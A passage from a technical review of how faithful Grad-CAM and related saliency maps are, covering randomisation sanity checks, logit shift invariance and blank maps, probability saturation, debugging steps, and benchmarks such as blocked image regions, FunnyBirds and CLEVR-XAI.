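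These results rest on visual comparison of a few examples, but they do refute the idea that guided backpropagation does not depend on the model. They also fit with the bug in the original code and with Nie and colleagues' finding that the convolutional layers shape the picture. They are weaker evidence on whether the picture reflects the class, because each comparison is between networks with different weights, and a network trained to ignore baboons may well have learned different convolutional filters. Nie and colleagues kept the network fixed and changed only the class, as did Sixt and colleagues, and the guided backpropagation picture stayed nearly the same.

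### Scores that reward noise

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticise the similarity measures. For patches $A$ and $B$ at the same position in two maps, one of the factors in SSIM is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}.$$

Here $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and $C$ is 0.01, identical patches give a factor of 1, and patches with no covariance give 0.005. A method that returned fresh random noise each time would therefore get an almost perfect score, even though its maps would contain no information. Plain gradients in deep ReLU networks statistically resemble noise, so part of their good result may come from that resemblance rather than from explaining the model better.

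Whether a method passes can depend on the measure of similarity. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) studied integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the image and then multiplies the average by the difference between the two. That multiplication copies the structure of the image into the map regardless of the weights. On an Inception network with scrambled weights, SSIM was about half as high without the multiplication. But the rank correlation fell close to zero as soon as they scrambled the last layer, with or without the multiplication. Integrated gradients therefore passed by rank correlation but looked much more doubtful by SSIM. Taking absolute values can also change the result. Binder and colleagues cite a note in which Sundararajan and Taly found that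 integrated gradients passes if the comparison keeps the signs.

### Scrambling that leaves the model partly intact

Another objection is that scrambling the later layers can't make the network respond to a part of the image that the first layers don't respond to. A faithful map should therefore leave that part dark both before and after the scrambling. Binder and colleagues scrambled everything above layer 12 of VGG-16 and found that areas such as a lake surface and grass stayed irrelevant.

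Strong activations also tend to remain influential, as Binder and colleagues prove for a unit with random weights. If one group of inputs is at least ten times as active as another of the same size, then by their formula the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of matching a positive contribution from the stronger one. The stronger group will therefore usually dominate the map, whichever random weights are drawn.

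ResNets complicate this further because their skip connections carry a layer's input around it and add it to the output. When Binder and colleagues scrambled a layer of a ResNet-34, the new logits were still clearly correlated with the old ones. The model had not changed much, so a faithful map shouldn't have changed much either. Such a map would be marked down if maps were scored by how much they change.

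They also found that methods ranked very differently on the scrambling test and on a removal test. In the removal test, they blurred the 30 image regions ranked highest in a map and measured the fall in the class probability, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than plain gradients and integrated gradients, although it does worse than both when the weights are scrambled. This need not mean that its maps explain the class, because blurring the most prominent edges in a photograph of a single object will probably lower that probability whether or not the map has anything to do with the chosen class.

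Binder and colleagues accept that a map should respond to the model. They object to using the similarity score to rank methods that pass, and recommend using it only as a yes-or-no check.

Researchers still use the test both to support explanation methods and to criticize them. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents low correlations after scrambling as support for its maps. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) scrambles layers from the top down, from the bottom up and one at a time. Eleven of its twelve correlations were between −0.18 and 0.30, but scrambling the fourth layer alone gave 0.92. It is hard to tell whether 0.92 is a failure or the correct result without knowing how much that layer affects the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, lists failing such checks as the typical fault of modified backward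 rules and gives guided backpropagation as its example.

### What a pass is worth

Passing the test shows only that a map responds to the weights, which is necessary for faithfulness but far from sufficient. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that this condition is too weak to separate existing methods usefully. Sixt and colleagues cite Viering and colleagues, who could alter Grad-CAM's maps arbitrarily by slightly changing the network's architecture. That kind of sensitivity to the model gives little reassurance that the maps are faithful.

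The test is also hard to apply to blank maps. Rank correlation is undefined for them, and SSIM gives 1 for two maps that are zero everywhere. In the "bus" example, both feature maps had negative weights for the class. If scrambling gave the two weights random signs, both would again be negative one time in four, and Grad-CAM would correctly return a second blank map, which SSIM would score as identical to the first.

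Grad-CAM can also respond to the weights and still be wrong every time. In the example with the flattened head, the map was blank although the logit was 14. Suppose scrambling happens to reverse the sign of every weight in the head. The logit becomes −14, and both active cells count against the class. The channel weights change from −0.75 and −0.5 to 0.75 and 0.5, so the heat map has values of 3 and 1 in those cells. The change from blank to bright passes the test, but the map was blank when the image supported the class and is bright when the image counts against it.

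## Does a blank map mean the model found no evidence?

With a pooled head, a blank Grad-CAM map means no location raised the class's logit above its bias. A softmax classifier's output depends on how the logits compare with each other, so a logit of zero has no special meaning. The first view is therefore not necessarily right to treat a blank map as a lack of evidence for the class.

### A logit has no fixed zero point

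Adding the same number $t$ to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged:

$$\frac{e^{y^c+t}}{\sum_r e^{y^r+t}}=\frac{e^t\,e^{y^c}}{e^t\sum_r e^{y^r}}=\frac{e^{y^c}}{\sum_r e^{y^r}}.$$

The number can differ from image to image, as long as it is the same for every class. Lerma and Lucas (2023) point out in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* that two networks can therefore give identical probabilities even though the gradients of their logits, which Grad-CAM uses, are very different.

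The earlier worked example, whose two feature maps average 1 and 0.5, shows how this can produce a blank map. Suppose the pooled head has no biases and only two classes, "dog" with weights of 1 and −1, and "bird" with weights of −1 and 0. The logits are 0.5 and −1, so "dog" gets a probability of 82%. Now suppose we subtract 2 from both classes' weights for the first feature map. For any image, both logits fall by twice that feature map's average, so the probabilities don't change.

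| | Weights for "dog" | Weights for "bird" | Logits | Probability of "dog" | Signed map for "dog" (top left, bottom right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1, −1 | −1, 0 | 0.5, −1 | 82% | 1, −0.5 |
| After | −1, −1 | −3, 0 | −1.5, −3 | 82% | −1, −0.5 |

The map for "dog" goes from bright at the top left to blank, although the classifier still gives every image the same probabilities. The new weights for "dog" are the ones that "bus" had in the earlier three-class example. The blank map seemed right there because "bus" had a probability of only 9%. Now "dog" has the same logit of −1.5 and the same blank map, but its probability is 82%. A blank map can therefore accurately reflect the logit and still be badly misleading about the prediction.

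Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, tried a shift like this on a VGG-19 network trained on ImageNet. They added up the activations in the top-left cell of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10, and added the result to every logit. The probabilities stayed the same, but Grad-CAM maps made from the logits moved to the upper left corner of the picture, whether the class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. Maps made from the probabilities didn't change. Further training would not undo the change to the network, because it has no effect on the training loss.

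The corner pattern is a little odd, because Grad-CAM's averaging should spread the change over the whole feature map. By the standard formula, every channel weight would rise by the same amount, and the map would brighten wherever total activation was high. By the same formula, subtracting a large enough multiple would make every channel weight negative, so the map would be blank for every class even though the probabilities were unchanged.

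Ordinary training probably doesn't produce shifts this extreme. The derivative of the usual training loss with respect to a logit is the class's probability minus its target, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These derivatives add up to zero over the classes, so plain gradient descent never changes the sum of a feature map's weights over all classes. With many classes, the average of those weights starts close to zero, and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pulls it closer. If the average is exactly zero for every feature map and the head has no biases, the logits add up to zero, so the largest is positive unless they are all zero. With a pooled head, the predicted class then has at least one positive cell. This may partly explain why the documented blank maps for confident predictions come from networks with flattened heads. A pooled head could still produce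 a blank map, because real heads have biases, and optimisers that scale each weight's step separately can let the averages drift.

Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, call the blank-map version of the problem "sign collapse". To fix it, they add a second head that puts each logit through its own sigmoid instead of a softmax. A sigmoid turns a logit of 0 into a probability of 50%, so zero has a meaning. They freeze the original network, train only the new head, and use it to draw the maps.

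The results were mixed. When the researchers multiplied bird photographs by their Grad-CAM maps, the average drop in class probability shrank from 46.38% to 19.07% for ResNet-50 but only from 38.88% to 35.66% for VGG-16. With Grad-CAM++ on VGG-16, it worsened from 31.11% to 33.98%. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM's accuracy in locating objects of a known class rose from 49.02% to 59.43% for VGG-16 but fell from 55.28% to 53.61% for ResNet-50. The maps also explain the new head, but the old softmax head still makes the prediction.

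### Comparing a class with its rivals

Grad-CAM works with any differentiable score, so a simpler remedy is to explain the difference between two logits. In the example, "dog" minus "bird" has weights of 2 and −1 both before and after the shift, so the signed map stays at 2 in the top left and −0.5 in the bottom right. These cells add up to 1.5, the lead of "dog" over "bird". With a pooled head, the cells always add up to the lead, excluding the biases, so the winning class's map against a rival can be blank only if the biases account for its lead.

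This comparison is also a better test of whether evidence is missing. In the three-class example, "bus" minus "dog" gives cells of −2 and 0, and "bus" minus "cat" gives 0 and −1. Neither map has a positive cell, so nothing in the image favoured "bus" over either of the other classes. This is a better reason than the negative logit to conclude that the blank map for "bus" was right.

*DiffGradCAM* (2025) also argues that a map should explain differences between logits, and shows that for two classes, softmax reduces to a sigmoid of the difference between their logits. But one step in its criticism of Grad-CAM is wrong. It states that because softmax outputs add up to 1, the gradient of the true class's logit equals minus the sum of the other logits' gradients. That is true of the gradients of the probabilities, but the gradients of the logits can add up to anything.

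With more than two classes, someone has to choose the rivals. The gradient of the probability contains one such choice. Write $p^c$ for the probability of class $c$. Rearranging the formula that Lerma and Lucas derive gives

$$\frac{\partial p^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}=p^c(1-p^c)\left(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}-\sum_{r\neq c}\frac{p^r}{1-p^c}\,\frac{\partial y^r}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right).$$

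The bracket is the gradient of the class's own logit minus a weighted average of its rivals' logit gradients, with more weight on likelier rivals. Anything that raises all the logits equally cancels out. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) makes contrastive Grad-CAM maps this way, by taking gradients from the softmax output and removing the ReLU.

A contrastive map leaves out whatever the classes have in common. If a network gives similar scores to two breeds of dog, the features of dogs in general will mostly cancel, even though they are the reason it scored both breeds above cars and furniture. A faint contrastive map over the animal would then be correct for the choice between breeds but misleading about why the network classified the animal as a dog.

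Some contrastive methods can also produce blank maps. *CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) starts from the gradient of the target class and removes the part that lies along the average gradient of the classes the model most often confuses the target with. Almost nothing would remain if the two gradients pointed in nearly the same direction, but the researchers checked 4,774 maps and found no case of this.

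The worked example shows a different way for CASE to fail. Apart from a common factor, the gradient for "dog" is (1, −1) over the two feature maps and the gradient for "bird" is (−1, 0). CASE removes the part of the "dog" gradient that lies along the "bird" gradient, which leaves (0, −1) and gives a blank map. This discards the first feature map, the one that most favours "dog" over "bird", because CASE removes a shared direction even when it affects the two class scores in opposite ways. The remaining gradient has 71% of its original length, so Williamson and colleagues' check would not have counted this map. The softmax shift also affects CASE. Adding 1 to both classes' weights for the second feature map doesn't change the probabilities, but it makes the CASE map bright in both active cells.

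### A clear map at a probability near zero

A Grad-CAM map can also highlight an object when the model gives its class almost no probability. Selvaraju and colleagues used a photograph of a dog and a cat, for which VGG-16 gave probabilities of 0.40 for "boxer" and 0.1 for "tiger cat". They then made changes too small for a person to notice, so that the network classified the photograph as "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "tiger cat" fell to $6.5\times10^{-17}$ and that of "boxer" to $1.1\times10^{-20}$. The Grad-CAM maps for those two classes still marked the cat and the dog.

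Selvaraju and colleagues present this as robustness to adversarial noise. It also follows fairly naturally from the fact that Grad-CAM explains a single logit. A probability of $6.5\times10^{-17}$ means the logit for "airliner" was about 37 higher than the one for "tiger cat". A rise in the "airliner" logit alone could have produced that lead, and the map for "tiger cat" doesn't depend on that logit. The attack did disturb the other logits somewhat, since the "boxer" logit went from about 1.4 above the "tiger cat" logit to nearly 9 below it.

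So the cat's features probably still supported the "tiger cat" logit, even though the model gave that class a tiny probability. A class can have a bright map and a tiny probability, or a blank map and a high probability.

### Probabilities too close to 0 or 1

Drawing the map from the probability removes the arbitrary zero point but adds a numerical problem. The factor $p^c(1-p^c)$ in front of the bracket is at most 0.25 and shrinks towards zero as the probability approaches 0 or 1. For "tiger cat" in the altered photograph, it is $6.5\times10^{-17}$. Rescaling would cancel the factor if computers used exact arithmetic and programs divided by exactly the largest cell, but they usually do neither.

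Lucas, Lerma and colleagues (2022), in *RSI-Grad-CAM*, studied the effect on 12,525 ImageNet images that VGG-19 had classified correctly. They rescaled each map $L$ with the formula

$$L_{\text{norm}}=\frac{L-\min L}{\max L-\min L+\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They called a map dark if its brightest value stayed below one half, which happens exactly when the range of the raw map is smaller than $\varepsilon$. Grad-CAM gave dark maps when the predicted probability was close to 1. For a picture of guitar picks that the network classified with a probability of 100%, the map was too faint to see.

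For example, suppose one class leads its only rival by 20 and the map of the difference between their logits peaks at 2. The factor $p(1-p)$ is about $2\times10^{-9}$, so the map drawn from the probability peaks at about $4\times10^{-9}$. With Lucas and colleagues' usual setting of $\varepsilon=10^{-8}$, the brightest cell is 0.29. With $\varepsilon=10^{-7}$, it is 0.04, which looks black. Rounding can have a similar effect. In 32-bit arithmetic, the largest number below 1 is about 0.99999994, so a lead of 18 rounds the probability to 1 and $1-p$ to zero.

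Cancellation between positive and negative gradients can't explain these dark maps, because Lucas and colleagues used a version of Grad-CAM that averages only the positive gradients. Their own method, like integrated gradients, accumulates the gradient along a path from a black image to the original. If the probability rises from 0.5 to almost 1, the effects add up to nearly 0.5, even if the probability is flat by the end of the path.

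Researchers disagree about whether to compute Grad-CAM from logits or probabilities. Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities, but recommend logits for Grad-CAM because its gradients vanish so easily. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses probabilities for Grad-CAM and related methods because probabilities carry more information about what distinguishes the class. It also found that the choice mattered less as the number of classes grew.

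Lerma and Lucas suggest the logarithm of the probability as a third option, but in their preliminary tests it rarely made a noticeable difference. In Grad-CAM it gives the same map as the probability, apart from the effects of rounding and $\varepsilon$, because the gradient of $\log p^c$ is the gradient of $p^c$ divided by $p^c$, and rescaling removes a constant divisor. A better target would be the log odds, $\log\big(p^c/(1-p^c)\big)$, whose gradient is the bracket in the formula above without the vanishing factor. A program should compute the log odds directly from the logits, since the probability may already have been rounded to 1.

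Users may not know whether their software takes gradients from the logits or the probabilities. Lerma and Lucas found programs called "Grad-CAM" that use the probabilities, which can be easier when the logits of someone else's model are hard to access. Other programs average only the positive gradients. The same network and image can therefore give a blank map in one program and a bright one in another.

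### One output for two answers

A yes-or-no classifier often has a single output, the logit $y$. The sigmoid of $y$ is the probability of "yes", and the sigmoid of $-y$ is the probability of "no", so the logit that supports "no" is $-y$. If a program computes the heat map from $y$ for an image that the network has confidently classified as "no", the map shows the evidence for "yes".

Suppose such a classifier has a pooled head with weights of −1 and −1. On the example's feature maps, its logit is −1.5, so it predicts "no" with a probability of 82%. As with "bus", the ordinary map is blank and the negated map is bright in both active cells. Here, those cells led to the "no" prediction, and the zero point isn't arbitrary, because a logit of 0 always means a probability of 50%. The ordinary map is blank only because it shows evidence for "yes" rather than for "no".

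*Attention IoU* (2025), which examines bias in classifiers of facial attributes, deals with this by taking the gradient of $|y|$. This negates the map when $y$ is negative. The paper says standard Grad-CAM can make maps only for positive predictions in such models. That is a bit too strong, because a negative prediction can still leave a few positive cells where something in the image counted toward "yes".

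Methods without gradients have the same difficulty. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) applied RISE, which hides random parts of an image and averages the masks according to the model's output, to a detector of AI-generated pictures. With one version of the detector, RISE returned a map for all 100 images, but only 4 maps had any positive values. The detector had classified the other 96 images as real, and masking them produced no evidence that they were AI-generated.

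### Silent units and disconnected layers

A signed map that is zero everywhere has different possible causes. The layer may have no activation, perhaps because the image is uniform or the network's ReLUs are stuck at zero. Or the feature maps may be active but the gradient is zero because every ReLU in a hidden layer of the head is off, as in the earlier example with one hidden unit.

In vision transformers, a map can be blank because of the layer Grad-CAM uses. Many of these models add a class token to the image patch tokens, and the classifier uses only the class token. After the last attention step, the patch tokens can't influence the class token. If Grad-CAM uses the patch tokens from the end of the last block, their gradients are exactly zero, and both the ordinary and the negated map are blank. Using the patch tokens from just before the last attention step avoids this, because they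 can still affect the class token there.

Software can break the connection between a layer and the output even when the layer matters to the prediction. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* also tried a method that multiplies a transformer's attention weights by their gradients, and all 100 maps came out blank. The model's software had returned attention weights computed separately from those used for the prediction. The returned weights had the right values but did not affect the output, so all 24 layers lacked a gradient, which the method treated as zero relevance. The researchers rejected the blank maps and gave the method no faithfulness score. That seems right, since a score of zero would have measured the broken connection.

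A program can also stop with an error when a gradient is missing, as in *Can't get Grad-CAM working on Sequential (backbone, clf) model*, a thread on the PyTorch forum. The user had frozen most of the network's layers for training and had not switched their gradients back on. The first attempt had also targeted the last layer of the feature extractor, which in a ResNet was the average pooling layer and had no locations to show. Switching the gradients on and choosing late convolutional layers produced a map. The corrected code also prints a warning if a map is all zeros, which would have helped in the AI-image study.

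### How often maps are blank

Few studies count blank maps. The network in *AgroVisNet* produced none for 200 photographs, but its true rate of blank maps could still be as high as about 1.5%.

Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco (2026), in *endoExplain*, audited classifiers of colonoscopy images and found one constant map among 6,000. The 6,000 appear to come from applying five saliency methods and a set of random maps to 1,000 images each. The constant map came from HiResCAM, which would mean one in 1,000 for HiResCAM and none in 1,000 for Grad-CAM. All the images showed a polyp, and every class-specific map explained the polyp class. But the main classifier's scores, adjusted to match observed frequencies, reached 0.80 for only 239 of the images. If blank maps were a dependable sign of weak evidence, the audit should probably have found more than one.

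These rates are weak evidence about other networks. AgroVisNet replaces ReLU with swish, a smooth function that gives small negative values for negative inputs. A negative channel weight multiplied by a negative activation is positive, so the map can have positive cells even if every channel weight is negative. Swish units also rarely have a gradient of exactly zero. The photographs were also unusually uniform, each showing a single leaf or root against a plain background, and the network classified 99.52% of the test images correctly.

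Among the 172 images that the main colonoscopy classifier, EfficientNet-B0, scored at 0.90 or higher, the brightest point lay outside the polyp in 50.6% of the Grad-CAM maps and 5.8% of the HiResCAM maps. Because EfficientNet-B0 has a pooled head, the two methods should give identical maps at the layer that feeds the head. The researchers must therefore have computed the maps at an earlier layer or used an implementation that doesn't follow the formulas exactly, and either could change how often a map is blank. Neither study tested a small network with a flattened head, like the banknote and digit classifiers that gave blank maps for confident predictions.

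### Finding the cause of a blank map

A few checks, in this order, separate most of the causes:

1. **Signed map.** Print its smallest and largest values before the ReLU and the rescaling. If the largest is positive, the evidence is there and the display has hidden it, most likely through the constant $\varepsilon$. If all the values are zero or missing, the next three checks should find the reason. If some are negative and none are positive, the calculation has worked, and the cause is either averaging or the choice of score.
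2. **Gradients.** A missing gradient points to frozen layers or a broken connection. Values around $10^{-9}$ suggest that the program is using a saturated probability. If the gradients within one feature map have both signs, compare the result with HiResCAM to see whether averaging made the map blank.
3. **Activations.** If every feature map is zero, no choice of weights can produce a heat map. Try another image to see whether the layer ever responds.
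4. **Layer.** Set the layer's output to zero and run the rest of the network. If no logit changes, the layer probably doesn't reach the classifier, or the program has attached itself to the wrong place.
5. **Target score.** Check the class number, and whether the program explains a logit or a probability. For a single output and a negative answer, explain $-y$. For a softmax classifier, subtract the logit of the likeliest rival and draw the map again. If the new map is bright, the zero point of the logit was responsible. If it is still blank and the head is pooled, no location in that layer favoured the class over its rival.

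## Does the map mark only what the model used?

A saliency map can also have the opposite error and highlight regions the model did not use. By Poolpol and colleagues' definition, a faithful map avoids both errors.

The averaging that can make a Grad-CAM map blank can also put colour in the wrong place. Take a flattened head with one fully connected layer and no bias, and a single feature map $A$ whose weights for the class are $G$:

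$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad G=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The logit is 1 × 4 = 4, and all of it comes from the top-left cell. The bottom-right cell has a weight of zero, so its value makes no difference to the logit. The four weights average 1, so Grad-CAM returns the feature map unchanged, while HiResCAM, which multiplies cell by cell, gives the true contributions:

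$$L^c=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad H^c=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Grad-CAM's brightest cell is the one that contributed nothing. After rescaling, the cell that produced the whole score is only a third as bright.

As with blank maps, averaging can cause this error if the network has a flattened head or the map is computed at an earlier layer, but not at the last convolutional layer of a network with a pooled head.

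### A network that can't use part of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, studied this error in networks that provably can't use part of the image. They began with a theorem about a small untrained network with one convolutional layer and ReLU, a max-pooling layer and a linear layer. They set the linear layer's weights to zero for the lower half of every pooled feature map, so the lower half of the image can't affect the logit, except for a thin strip where it meets the upper half. The filters and the remaining weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero.

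The theorem states that if the network has more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected value at a cell is positive wherever the patch of image behind the cell isn't completely black. The lower bound on that value rises with the brightness of the patch and the number of filters. This bound is the same in both halves of the image, although only the upper half can affect the logit.

This happens because each channel weight comes from the upper half but multiplies the whole feature map. With random weights, the channel weights are as likely to be negative as positive, and so is each cell of the signed map. The ReLU then removes the negative values, which leaves a positive average. A given cell in the lower half will be bright for about half of the random draws and dark for the rest, so the theorem doesn't mean that every such network colours the lower half.

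The theorem covers only random weights. Taimeskhanov and colleagues defend the restriction to one linear layer by pointing out that this design has been dominant since ResNet. But ResNet averages each feature map before its linear layer, so it can't ignore half of a feature map in the way the theorem requires.

Their experiment used a trained variant of VGG16 whose last convolutional layer has a 14 by 14 grid of cells. In the first fully connected layer, they permanently set the weights for the lowest nine rows of cells to zero. The cells above those rows still respond to some pixels further down, so only the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, have no influence at all. The network was still a reasonable classifier. It classified 66.5% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same design without the zeroed weights.

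The researchers then made two sets of 100 images, with one image in each set for each of 100 kinds of animal. Every image shows one animal above the border and another of the same kind in the strip below it. For the first set, they joined the top of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom of another from the same class. For the second, they used the image generator DALL·E 3 to draw one animal stacked on another, then cropped the results to fit.

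They measured how much of each enlarged heat map $\Lambda$ lay in the strip:

$$\mu(\Lambda)=\frac{\lVert\Lambda_{\text{bottom 54 rows}}\rVert_2}{\lVert\Lambda\rVert_2}.$$

The symbol $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ stands for the square root of the sum of the squared values. A map that leaves the strip dark scores 0, and one that is equally bright everywhere scores $\sqrt{54/224}$, or about 0.49. The average scores, multiplied by 100, were:

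| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM don't use gradients but did about as badly as Grad-CAM, so noisy gradients can't explain the poor results. The seven methods that coloured the strip all give each feature map a single weight. Eigen-CAM, which shows the main pattern in the activations and ignores the class, did slightly worse than a uniform map would.

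The scores make the error look somewhat larger than it is. A score of 22.7 means that about 5% of the map's squared brightness lies in the strip, so a typical Grad-CAM map was mostly in the part of the image that the network could use. But any brightness in the strip is wrong, and a user of an ordinary network could not tell which part of the map to ignore.

### What HiResCAM leaves out

HiResCAM gets a perfect score of zero because a cell with no connection to the output always has a gradient of exactly zero, whatever the rest of the head looks like. The score doesn't come from HiResCAM's proof, which requires a head with one fully connected layer, while this network has three.

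Taimeskhanov and colleagues also found that HiResCAM misses parts of the image that can affect the prediction. Its gradients are zero in all nine blocked rows of cells, so its enlarged map is always blank from pixel row 89 down. The blank area covers 61% of the image, including 37% that can affect the class score. Only the remaining 24% has no influence on it.

Receptive fields explain the gap. The lowest row of cells that the head can use is centred about 72 pixels from the top of the image. In VGG16's last convolutional layer, a cell's receptive field extends 98 pixels in each direction, so these cells respond to pixels as far down as row 170, where the strip begins. If an animal's paw at row 150 raised the logit, HiResCAM would show its effect much higher up, in the cells that carried the signal to the head. HiResCAM's guarantee covers only the cells of a feature map, not pixels.

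### How far Grad-CAM departs from HiResCAM

Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on two common classifiers, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121. They replaced the pooled heads with a single fully connected layer because the two methods produce identical maps with pooled heads. HiResCAM is exact for a fully connected head of this kind, so its distance from the truth is zero by definition.

For Grad-CAM, they calculated the L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012. The averages for the 20 object classes ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes, both with the ResNet. If the maps run from 0 to 1, nine cells changing from black to full brightness would produce a distance of 3, which is a large error on a coarse map.

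They also ran a crowd study with 250 pairs of ResNet maps, each pairing a Grad-CAM map with a HiResCAM map, shown side by side without labels. Five workers answered each of three questions about every pair, which gave 3,750 answers from 42 people. The workers more often chose Grad-CAM's highlight as bigger for 16 of the 20 classes, as smoother or rounder for all 20, and as more focused on the object for 18. For dogs, 71% of the answers rated Grad-CAM's highlight bigger and 14% HiResCAM's. Potted plants were the main exception, with 22% choosing Grad-CAM's as bigger and 68% HiResCAM's.

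So people tended to see the less accurate map as the better picture of the object. Draelos and Carin suggest that Grad-CAM enlarges the highlight by overemphasizing a few strong feature maps, which happen to cover more of the object. This effect doesn't always make the map look better. In two chest scans, Grad-CAM highlighted the body wall and the heart for lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

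### Why overlap with the object is a poor test

Many studies score a saliency map by its intersection over union (IoU) with the object, which is the area that the highlight and the object share divided by the total area they cover together. Draelos and Carin argue that IoU should never be used to measure faithfulness, because it assumes that the model used the object itself to recognise it. If a model identifies trains by their tracks or boats by the water, a faithful map will highlight those instead and get a low IoU. Users need explanations partly to catch such models, and IoU penalises methods that expose them.

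In their results, Grad-CAM had a mean IoU of 31.8% on the ResNet, compared with 29.1% for HiResCAM. On the DenseNet, the figures were 29.4% and 28.9%. Ranking the methods by IoU would therefore have favored Grad-CAM on both networks, although HiResCAM was exact for both.

IoU is still useful for judging the model if the map is already known to be faithful, because a low IoU then suggests that the model relies on the background. Draelos and Carin say that only a proof can establish that a method is faithful to a type of model. That seems a little too strict. A proof covers only networks that meet its assumptions, and an experiment can at least show that a map is wrong, as the experiment with the blocked rows did.

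### Grids of photographs

Researchers can also test a map on images built so that they know where the evidence is. In the grid pointing game, the researcher joins four photographs of different classes into a 2 by 2 grid and draws the map for one of the classes. The researcher uses only photographs that the network classifies individually with a probability of at least 99%. The score is the share of the map's positive values that falls in the correct quarter, so a uniform map scores 25%.

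Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, found that Grad-CAM did well at this game when it used the final convolutional layer. Much of that success came from the choice of layer, since multiplying gradients by activations cell by cell in the same layer worked about as well, while multiplying gradients by pixели values worked badly. The target also fills a quarter of the image, which is large enough to suit a coarse map.

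The researchers point out that a faithful map can highlight the wrong quarter. If two quarters show different breeds of dog, fur in one may raise the logit for the breed in the other, and the map would then highlight that fur.

They designed a stricter version, called DiFull, to rule this out. It runs each quarter through the convolutional layers separately and gives each one its own head, so the other three quarters can't affect its class score. They also put photographs of the same class in the top-left and bottom-right quarters. When Grad-CAM was applied to the top-left quarter's score, it highlighted both photographs, even though the bottom-right one had no influence on that score. Grad-CAM uses the same channel weights in every quarter, so two identical photographs would get identical highlights. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods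 via Systematic Evaluations*, got the same result with larger networks, including VGG19 and ResNet-152.

This is a real error, but DiFull creates the conditions for it. An ordinary ResNet pools the whole grid, so both photographs would raise the class score and Grad-CAM would be right to mark both. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that DiFull is a constructed setting. Passing DiFull is also weak evidence that a method is faithful. Guided backpropagation scored almost perfectly because no signal can travel back along a connection that doesn't exist, but its maps barely depend on the class. DiFull also can't check whether a map marks the right things within the connected quarter.

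### Birds with removable parts

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) controlled much smaller pieces of evidence. They rendered cartoon birds of 50 invented species, each with a unique combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. They could then render the same bird without its beak to measure how much the beak contributed to the logit. They also trained the networks on birds with missing parts, so the altered test images were not unfamiliar.

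Three of their measures bear on Grad-CAM's accuracy. The first is the share of unimportant parts and background objects that a map leaves unmarked, where "unimportant" means that removing the item lowers the logit by less than 5%. The second is the rank correlation between a part's brightness in the map and its effect on the logit. The third is whether maps for two classes each favour their own class's parts, and guessing would score 50%. The overall score combines these measures with tests of whether the map includes all the important parts.

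| Network | Unimportant items left unmarked | Rank correlation for parts | Correct class comparisons | Overall score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 87% | 0.50 | 93% | 0.86 |
| ResNet-50 | 74% | 0.10 | 78% | 0.69 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91% | 0.40 | 48% | 0.66 |

Hesse and colleagues tested six methods on VGG16. Grad-CAM had the best overall score, but it still marked 13% of the unimportant items. With ResNet-50, it marked 26% of them, and its ranking of the parts was close to random.

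Grad-CAM scored lower on the ResNet than on VGG16, although the proofs suggest the opposite, since its cells are exact contributions in a ResNet but not in VGG16. The drop is partly due to the ResNet itself, because all six methods scored lower on it. But Grad-CAM's score fell the most, closely followed by that of RISE, which also gives coarse maps. Hesse and colleagues suspect that coarse methods do badly because the parts are fairly small. ResNet-50's cells are twice as far apart as VGG16's, so a single cell may well cover the beak, an eye and some background, and even an exact value for that cell can't show which of them mattered.

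### Questions about a single object

Grad-CAM did worst on CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark of questions about computer-generated scenes, each with 3 to 10 simple solid objects on a plain grey surface. A typical question asks what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of, so the evidence should be on that one object. The network answered 98.2% of these simple questions correctly.

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* reports the share of each map's total brightness that fell on the relevant object. The averages were 9% for Grad-CAM, 18% for deconvolution, 58% for guided backpropagation and 85% for layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the network in proportion to each unit's contribution. Grad-CAM scored lowest even though the researchers had discarded its blank maps and chosen the best of three layers for it.

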